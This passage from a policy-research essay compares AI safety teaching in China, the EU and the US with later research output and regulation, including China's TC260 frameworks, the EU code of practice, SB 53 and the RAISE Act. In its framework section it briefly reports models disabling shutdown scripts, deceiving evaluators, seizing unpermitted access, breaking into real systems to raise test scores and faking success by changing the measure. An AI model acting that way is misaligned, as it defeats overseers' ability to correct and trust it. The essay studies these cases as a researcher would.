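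Employment is also a crude measure of what people study. Kristy Loke, a MATS research fellow who contributed to *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026), works on China's AI governance. This description doesn't show whether the programme led Loke to the subject or chose Loke because of it. To find out whether a course changes students' interests, its organisers would have to ask applicants before and after the course which problems they most want to work on, then compare the students' answers with those of people they turned away.

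### What Chinese researchers publish

A less direct test is to compare the topics a country teaches with the topics of its published papers. According to Concordia AI's *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024), Chinese researchers produced nearly 15 papers a month on the safety of frontier AI in the six months before May 2024, up from six a month in the previous seven months. The monthly count reached about 36 in June 2025 and 57 in April 2026, according to figures from Concordia's July 2026 edition reported in EconoTimes' *China's AI Safety Output Rises, but Independent Funding Remains Unclear* (2026).

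Alignment was the most common subject of these papers in 2024, although someone who knew only the Fudan textbook would expect most of them to be about attacks. Work on robustness was also strong and included research on backdoors in web-shopping agents. Few researchers were studying the internals of frontier models.

Part of this mismatch arises because Concordia counted only papers on large general models or on AI models for scientific research, and excluded work on the security of model weights and training data. Much of what the Fudan textbook teaches, such as an attack on a small image classifier, would not qualify. Hendrycks's textbook clearly influenced Concordia, which based its categories partly on it. But that influence affected how Concordia sorted the papers, not what researchers chose to study.

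By 2026 many Chinese papers had close Western counterparts. The show notes for *Nathan Goes to China*, an episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution about a visit that July, pair Chinese work on self-replication, deception and models that behave differently when tested with similar Western studies. The host chose the pairs himself, so they show that the overlap exists but not how large it is. When Tsinghua University launched an AI safety hub, speakers credited the British AI Security Institute and American groups such as METR and Redwood Research in their slides. One large Chinese technology company uses an AI agent to read American discussions of AI safety and write a daily report. People who follow foreign research this closely can learn what others are working on without a course.

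The host also estimates that researchers in the United States and other English-speaking countries produce between 50 and a few hundred such papers a month. That range is too wide to show whether China produces about as many or far fewer.

News events also affect what researchers study. When OpenClaw, an AI agent, became a craze in China, AI Safety in China described several responses from researchers. Tsinghua and Ant Group produced a security framework, the Beijing AI Safety Institute produced an audit tool, and a team from two universities and a state think tank disclosed a vulnerability and wrote a patch. These responses are what one would expect from people trained in computer security, so training may influence how researchers approach a problem more than which problem they choose. However, security flaws need patching whatever the researchers studied at university, so the responses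 may not reflect their training.

A lack of training may sometimes explain why a topic is missing. During his visit, the host repeatedly asked whether anyone was trying to base an AI system's values on Confucian thought, and found nobody. One professor told him that their generation knew little traditional philosophy because "we're all engineers". This is a single anecdote, and Shanghai AI Lab had already built a test that covers Chinese values such as harmony. Still, it seems more plausible that people avoid subjects they never learned than that they research everything they were taught.

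### Funding and employers

Of the 28 key Chinese research groups that Concordia identified in 2026, 20 were at universities. EconoTimes quotes Nick Corvino, who wrote in the newsletter ChinaTalk that independent safety researchers in China have "basically no money". Published figures don't show how much they receive. Chinese law also makes foreign help difficult. A foreign non-profit must register an office in China or work through a Chinese partner, and money for temporary projects must go through the partner's bank account.

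Two students could take the same BlueDot course, come to the same conclusions, and still end up working on different problems because support for research differs between places. A graduate in California who wants to work on an unpopular idea can look for a donor, while one in Beijing would more likely need a professor who is already interested in it.

Jobs in industry also affect what students research. Graylin and colleagues report that China's leading AI companies generally treat safety as a matter of compliance, not a research priority. That may be changing. In October 2026, AI Safety in China covered DeepSeek's work on reward hacking and a new safety department at ByteDance. If other companies create similar departments, Chinese research on these subjects could grow quickly even if universities don't change what they teach.

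The influence of employers is easier to see in the United States. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) examined 1,178 papers on safety and reliability from January 2020 to March 2025. The papers came from five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and six American universities, including Stanford, MIT and Berkeley. Strauss and colleagues used a language model to help sort the papers by topic.

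One study found that AI companies had concentrated increasingly on alignment and on testing models before release, while universities had come to do almost all the research on bias. Many company researchers trained at universities like these, so if education decided their topics, company and university researchers should have more similar interests.

Strauss and colleagues blame commercial incentives. A company that investigates whether its own chatbot is biased or addictive may produce evidence for a lawsuit or a regulator. This explanation is plausible and fits the decline of bias research at companies as they began to sell their models. But the researchers' own preferences could produce the same pattern, since people who care most about discrimination may avoid working for AI companies. Strauss and colleagues did not record which courses the researchers had taken or what they had wanted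 to study before they were hired.

Incentives can't explain everything, because the universities also neglected some important subjects. Only 4% of the companies' papers and 6% of the universities' dealt with high-stakes problems of AI in use, such as persuasion, misinformation, medical and financial uses, or copyright. Academics may lack the data to study these problems. A student who wanted to study emotional reliance after Barak's class on it would need records of how people use chatbots over months, and the companies hold most of them.

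Published papers also leave out some of what companies study. Strauss and colleagues note that companies increasingly keep their findings to themselves, so a graduate who investigates bias at one may never appear in a count of published papers.

Courses about catastrophe are harder to judge. Silva found very few conference papers mainly about control, scheming or similar dangers. This might mean the courses have had little influence on research, but most are so new that their students had barely had time to publish.

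### How long the lessons last

The students in the Peking University survey had left school about one to four years earlier, so some of the attitudes they learned there had lasted at least that long. A course's effects would have to last longer to shape the research its students later lead. Someone who took Barak's course in 2025 and started a doctorate the next year might finish in 2031, and would usually have to wait several more years before leading a group and choosing its topics.

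General ideas are more likely to stay useful that long than particular techniques. Researchers demonstrated backdoors in image classifiers in 2017, and students still use the concept to understand attacks on language models. But a student taught that defensive distillation was a reliable defence would have had to discard that belief as soon as Carlini and Wagner published their attacks.

AI is also changing how people do research. In *Import AI 454*, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark (2026) describes an experiment in which a team of Claude agents carried out alignment research in parallel. Each agent had a separate working environment, but they posted findings to a shared forum and stored copies of their code for one another. Their score was the share of a performance gap that their methods closed. After 800 hours of combined work, which cost about $18,000, it reached 0.97 out of 1. The best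 method scored 0.94 on a new set of mathematics problems but only 0.47 on coding, which was still twice the human baseline.

Many student projects in alignment and security courses test a method on a data set. If AI agents take over much of this work, graduates will have less use for the techniques they practised. They will still have to decide which problems to give the agents and whether a high score means that a method works. What a course teaches about which harms matter could then influence research more than its programming exercises do.

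## Do textbooks predict what regulators do?

The best evidence that teaching can change what officials do comes from economics. From 1976 to 1998, the Manne Economics Institute for Federal Judges ran a two-week course for American judges, and by the early 1990s almost half of sitting federal judges had attended. *Ideas Have Consequences* (Ash, Chen and Naidu, 2024) compares how judges ruled before and after the course.

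### An economics course for judges

The judges learned about prices, property rights, regulation and basic statistics from lecturers including Milton Friedman and Paul Samuelson. Corporations and pro-business foundations supplied much of the money, which paid for the judges' stay at a beachside hotel. The organisers invited economists of different political views, but a regular instructor recalled that the liberal ones taught subjects such as supply and demand, where their politics made little difference.

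Ash and colleagues compared the change in each attendee's decisions after the course with the change among other judges in the same court over the same years. A simple comparison of attendees with other judges would prove little, because judges who already liked markets might have been keener to attend. The organisers admitted applicants in the order they applied, and for about a decade the course was oversubscribed, so judges could not easily attend just when their views began to shift. Courts also assign cases more or less at random, so attendees did not get a different mix of cases afterwards. Ash and colleagues concede that they can't completely rule out selection in the timing of attendance. Some judges also took advanced courses later, which may account for part of the effect.

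After the course, appeal judges used more economic language in their opinions and voted more often against regulatory agencies, particularly in labour and environmental cases. Trial judges became more likely to send offenders to prison. This fits the theory of deterrence that the law-and-economics movement promoted, in which a severe penalty can make up for a low chance of being caught.

Ash and colleagues also cite two studies of other officials. Utility regulators who took a finance course set prices closer to what finance theory recommends, and Brazilian mayors changed their policies after researchers told them the results of policy experiments. The researchers chose at random which mayors to inform, so selection can't explain the result of that study.

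An AI safety textbook probably has less effect on regulators than studying economics had on the judges. The judges already held office and could apply a lesson to the next close case, whereas most readers of the Fudan textbook are graduate students. A judge also decides cases alone or on a small panel, but officials who write AI rules must negotiate with ministries, legislators and companies. Finally, the judges learned one method that applied to many kinds of case, while a regulator who had studied with both Oprea and Hendrycks would have two different lists of priorities.

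Training for serving officials, such as the Politburo's study session or the courses that the American AI Training Act requires for federal buyers, is a closer match. If agencies trained their buyers at different times, researchers could repeat the judges study with contracts, counting how often buyers asked for error rates for different groups before and after the course. Until someone does that, the available test is a cruder comparison between the definition of safety a country teaches and the rules it writes.

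### China's framework from 2024 to 2026

TC260 published its *AI Safety Governance Framework Version 1.0* in September 2024, under the guidance of the Cyberspace Administration of China, the main internet regulator. The framework's drafters could not rule out that future AI would acquire resources, copy itself, become self-aware and compete with humans for control, according to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026). The Fudan textbook, published in Chinese in 2024, has no chapter on these dangers.

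Version 2.0 followed a year later. The drafters now imagined a sudden leap in a system's intelligence before it sought power, and they added a principle of "trusted application, preventing loss of control". They also warned that terrorists could use AI to learn about nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, and that open-source models make it easier for criminals to train malicious ones (Sheehan and Singer, 2025, *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*). Their remedies included circuit breakers for extreme situations, but for flaws that spread from open-source models they proposed only to assess the problem more thoroughly.

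The first version of TC260's AI Safety Governance Framework covered risks from AI itself and from its use, and the second added indirect effects on society, as the law professor Wen Yuheng explains in China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026). *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), published on 14 September 2026, keeps these three classes.

- *Inherent risks* come from weaknesses in models, algorithms, data and computing equipment.
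- *Application risks* arise when people use AI wrongly or maliciously, or when agents and robots act in the world.
- *Derivative risks* are effects on society, the environment, culture and ethics, and at the extreme an escape from human control.

Loss of control now appears in more than one class of risk. Under inherent risks, TC260 lists models that break rules to finish a task, take permissions nobody gave them, deceive evaluators or refuse instructions. A box gives reported cases, including models that disabled a shutdown script and models that broke into real systems to improve a test score. In 2024 TC260 had treated loss of control as something that future AI might do, but two years later it listed some of the same behaviour, alongside hallucination, as a fault in existing models.

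In the preface, TC260 sees signs that AI has begun to improve itself recursively and thinks people should watch whether its speed and direction will exceed human foresight and control. TC260 also wants work on internationally agreed rules for catastrophic risks. The longest of the three appendices, at nine pages in Chinese, is a framework for managing risks from agents. The other two, on grading risks and on principles for trustworthy AI, total five pages.

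Someone who knew only the Fudan textbook would recognise part of this. Two of the inherent class's 17 headings, injection attacks and data poisoning, are mainly about attacks on a model or its data. Attackers could also exploit several of the others, such as flaws in software components. But attacks and defences take up most of the textbook, so its priorities are quite different.

The national-security definition explains some headings better. TC260 counts export controls by "certain countries" (个别国家) as an inherent safety risk because the controls can cut off the supply of chips and software. Sheehan and Singer point out that an AI system outside human control would be outside the Communist Party's control, so an official who had never studied alignment would have a reason to worry about such a system.

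Xingjun Ma, one of the Fudan textbook's three authors, has moved in the same direction as the framework, and the book would have been a poor guide even to his own work two years later. Zhang (2026), in *当AI开始自己升级自己，人类如何握住方向盘？* ("When AI Starts Upgrading Itself, How Can Humans Keep Hold of the Wheel?"), reports that Ma's team now studies how AI could improve itself safely. In that research, Ma found that a model sometimes reported success after changing how success was measured. Ma thinks that talk of an AI doomsday is exaggerated but that control will become a real problem if safety falls behind.

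### What Chinese companies have to test

Framework 3.0 is a voluntary benchmark. The national standards of April 2025 have more force. They are officially only recommendations, but AI Safety in China reports that in practice regulators expect generative AI providers to follow them, and to submit keyword lists and test data when they register.

The basic standard names 31 risks in five categories: violations of core socialist values, discrimination, commercial misconduct, infringement of people's rights, and risks specific to particular fields. A companion standard requires developers to fine-tune a model on at least 200 examples for each risk. An early technical document also mentioned models that deceive people, copy themselves or help make weapons. The drafters removed that passage before publishing the draft standard, and the final version does not include it either.

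These standards match Chinese teaching about attacks only loosely. Both the standards and the teaching concern systems already in use and define success by tests that an engineer can run. But the standards mostly cover the content of a model's answers, and a model can give a forbidden answer without being attacked. The required course on national security, which puts political security first, is a better guide to the first category.

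In a November 2025 report, the state think tank CAICT ranked AI risks by how severe the harm would be, how likely it is, and how mature the technology is, according to AI Safety in China. CAICT gave data leaks by chatbots medium priority because they are likely but not very severe. It gave loss of control over human-level AI medium to low priority because it judged this very severe but unlikely in the near term.

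Hendrycks's risk equation could reverse this order with the same facts, because it can rank a severe but unlikely disaster above a minor harm that is likely. CAICT apparently marks down unlikely risks more than the equation does. Its report also came out before the break-ins of 2026, so CAICT might now rank the risk higher by its own criteria.

CAICT was more worried about misuse. It tested 15 open-source coding models and found that people without expertise got working attack code in 32.7% of attempts. It rated two models high-risk and nine medium-risk. The test concerns attackers who use a model to harm others, which is a different problem from protecting models against attack, as the Fudan textbook teaches engineers to do.

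The gap between the standards and the framework may close, because part of it is a delay between stating a concern and writing a test for it. TC260 published a draft plan for technical standards four months after version 1.0, and could easily do the same after version 3.0. In guidelines issued in May 2026, Chinese regulators told developers to get better at detecting and blocking improper behaviour by agents. AI Safety in China's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* reports that a standards body has also mapped 11 threats from agents and proposed eight new standards.

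### Europe's code of practice

The European Union's AI Act has separate rules for high-risk uses, such as hiring, and for the most capable general-purpose models. In July 2025, the Commission published a code of practice for these models, which companies can sign to show how they meet their duties under the Act. Its safety and security chapter requires signatories to assess four systemic risks.

- *Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear*: a model helps someone to cause an attack or accident with such materials.
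- *Loss of control*: people can no longer reliably direct, change or shut down a model.
- *Cyber offence*: a model enables large, sophisticated cyberattacks, for example on infrastructure.
- *Harmful manipulation*: a model distorts the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or of people who make important decisions.

European courses on trustworthy AI would have prepared a student well for the Act's high-risk rules but badly for the code. The courses cover biased data, documentation, human oversight and explanations, and the Act sets requirements on each. The first draft of the code included large-scale discrimination among the systemic risks, but it is not one of the four in the final text. Signatories must still consider whether a model creates other systemic risks, including risks to fundamental rights.

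The high-risk rules and the code would treat the biased hiring model differently. Its supplier and the employer would have duties under the high-risk rules even if it screened applicants for one small company. The code would apply only if the tool ran on one of the most capable models, and that model's developer would then assess risks that are much larger in scale than one company's hiring.

### Catastrophic risk in California and New York

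California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, gives a numerical definition of catastrophe. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage to property, in a single incident. The model must also do at least one of the following:

- give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
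- carry out a cyberattack, or act in a way that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- evade the control of its developer or user.

The RAISE Act, as New York's legislature first passed it in June 2025, defined "critical harm" as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion of damage, caused through weapons of the same kinds or through criminal conduct by a model acting with little human involvement. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after lawmakers agreed to amendments based on California's SB 53. The amended act defines catastrophic risk in much the same way as SB 53, including the threshold of 50 people.

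The words "single incident" exclude harm spread across many separate events. If a chatbot contributed to 60 suicides in 60 separate conversations, no incident would reach the threshold, though more people would have died than in an accident that just met it. A hiring model that turned away a million women would not count either. The Claude models that broke into outside systems in 2026 did escape the limits their testers intended, but they caused far less than $1 billion in damage.

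Both laws are close to the definition that Hendrycks and Barak teach. They deal with rare and severe events, include misuse and loss of control, and leave ordinary discrimination to other laws. But Hendrycks also covers arms races between companies and the concentration of power, which are not in the statutory definitions.

### How the predictions score

The test gives a country's teaching credit when the main subject of some prominent local courses is also the main subject of a rule.

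| | Prominent teaching | Rules that fit | Rules that do not fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | Attacks on data and models | The 2025 standards, loosely | Framework 3.0 on loss of control and self-improvement |
| European Union | Rights and fairness | High-risk rules in the AI Act | The code's four systemic risks |
| United States | Catastrophe | SB 53 and the RAISE Act | Federal training and buying rules on discrimination, privacy and political slant |

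One match and one mismatch in each place is weak evidence that textbooks predict rules. Suppose there are five definitions of the problem, each government issues two sets of rules, and each set covers two of the definitions at random. A textbook that teaches one definition would match exactly one set 48% of the time, both 16%, and neither 36%, so one match and one mismatch is the most likely result even if teaching has no influence on the rules.

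The score also depends on which textbook represents a place. The *AI Safety Atlas* comes from France. A reader who treated it as the European textbook would have predicted the code's concern with loss of control but missed the high-risk rules. Oprea's course in Boston would have been a poor guide to SB 53. Most of the definitions are taught in several countries, so someone who already knows the rules can nearly always find a local course that seems to have predicted them.

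### Laws that shape courses

In Europe, the order of events suggests that policy influenced teaching more than the reverse. The Commission's experts published their seven requirements in 2019, the Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, and the EU adopted it in 2024. The ETH Zurich course that linked the Act to technical tests and the comparison of European and Chinese law by Weuts and colleagues both date from 2025. Teachers had a practical reason to cover rules that their students would soon have to follow.

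Government rules also shape education in China. The student security contest in Shanghai cites four laws and regulations as its basis, and the government tells universities which national-security doctrine to teach. A Chinese course may therefore match a Chinese rule only because the teacher had read the rule.

In America, by contrast, Hendrycks's textbook went online before California passed SB 53. But the textbook and the law have a more direct connection than students. They resemble each other partly because some of the same people promoted the idea of catastrophic risk in both classrooms and legislatures. In 2024 the political arm of Hendrycks's Center for AI Safety co-sponsored SB 1047, an earlier California bill on catastrophic harm. Newsom vetoed it, then asked a group of academics for advice, and their report informed SB 53.

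The textbooks and university courses are also too new to have affected regulators much. Barak's first Harvard class began in the same month that Newsom signed SB 53. A student who read the Fudan textbook at 23, when it was published in 2024, will still be in their twenties when China issues the next few versions of its framework. Even if these courses change students' minds as much as the Manne Institute changed judges', the effect could hardly show in regulators' decisions in 2026. Short programmes for people who already work in government could have had an effect sooner.

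### Leaders, events and shared experts

Political leaders can put a subject into a document without relying on a textbook. In July 2026 Xi Jinping called for measures to "forestall loss of control", according to MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a collection of Chinese statements by an American research institute. Xi also asked for laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response. Two months later, principle 1.5 of Framework 3.0 listed those four in the same order.

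Ideas may also have passed upwards, from TC260 to Xi. The principle already had its title in 2025, and Xi's speech distinguished inherent from derivative risks, the terms TC260 had used for two of its three classes. DigiChina's *Forum* describes the speech as Xi's first known mention of loss of control over AI, but an analyst there doubts that it shows concern about alignment as foreign researchers understand it. The examples in Framework 3.0 are better evidence of that concern among its drafters than in Xi.

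Events may also explain the change in Chinese policy. A speaker in ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?* attributes it largely to the development of the technology, and partly to groups in China that raised the issue with the leadership. This fits TC260's documents, which give agents more and more space and cite recent break-ins. But it doesn't explain why loss of control appeared in version 1.0, two years before those break-ins. China had acknowledged the danger even earlier, when it signed the Bletchley Declaration.

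International expert documents help explain why rules in different places list similar dangers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which Yoshua Bengio led with more than 100 experts, divides risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic effects. The table compares some of these risks with the rules.

| Risk | International report | EU code | SB 53 | Chinese framework, 2.0 or 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
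| Chemical or biological weapons | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Cyberattacks | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Loss of control | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Manipulation of people | Yes | Yes | No | Yes, by robots that people become attached to |
| Effects on jobs | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Forbidden political content | No | No | No | Yes |

The first three rows are the same everywhere, although local courses on AI safety differ a great deal. The 2026 report can't have caused this similarity, since it came out in February, after the European code and SB 53. But the first full edition came out in January 2025, before both, and Bengio chaired one of the groups that drafted the code.

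Chinese experts take part in the same work. The prominent Chinese scholars Xue Lan and Zhang Ya-Qin sat on the committee that drafted the 2025 Singapore Consensus, a list of research priorities from more than 100 experts. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) came out in July, two months before Framework 3.0, and has a section on how to assess the risk of losing control. Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge led a report for China's World Internet Conference in November 2025. The report proposed emergency plans that could halt a model's deployment. The Cyberspace Administration, which organises the conference, also guides TC260's work on the framework.

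Ordinary policy research also draws on work from abroad. ChinAI points out that a 2025 CAICT report on AI safety, written partly by people from two ministries, cites a German study of jailbreaks, an international list of software weaknesses and Stanford's annual AI index. Its writers could learn about a new danger from a recent paper, perhaps years before it reaches students in a textbook.

Regulators with access to the same documents can still write different rules. Officials in Beijing, Brussels and Sacramento could all read about loss of control, but only the Chinese drafters put it in the same document as political content and foreign export controls. The international documents seem to explain the entries these rules share better than local textbooks do, while national law and politics explain more of what each government adds.
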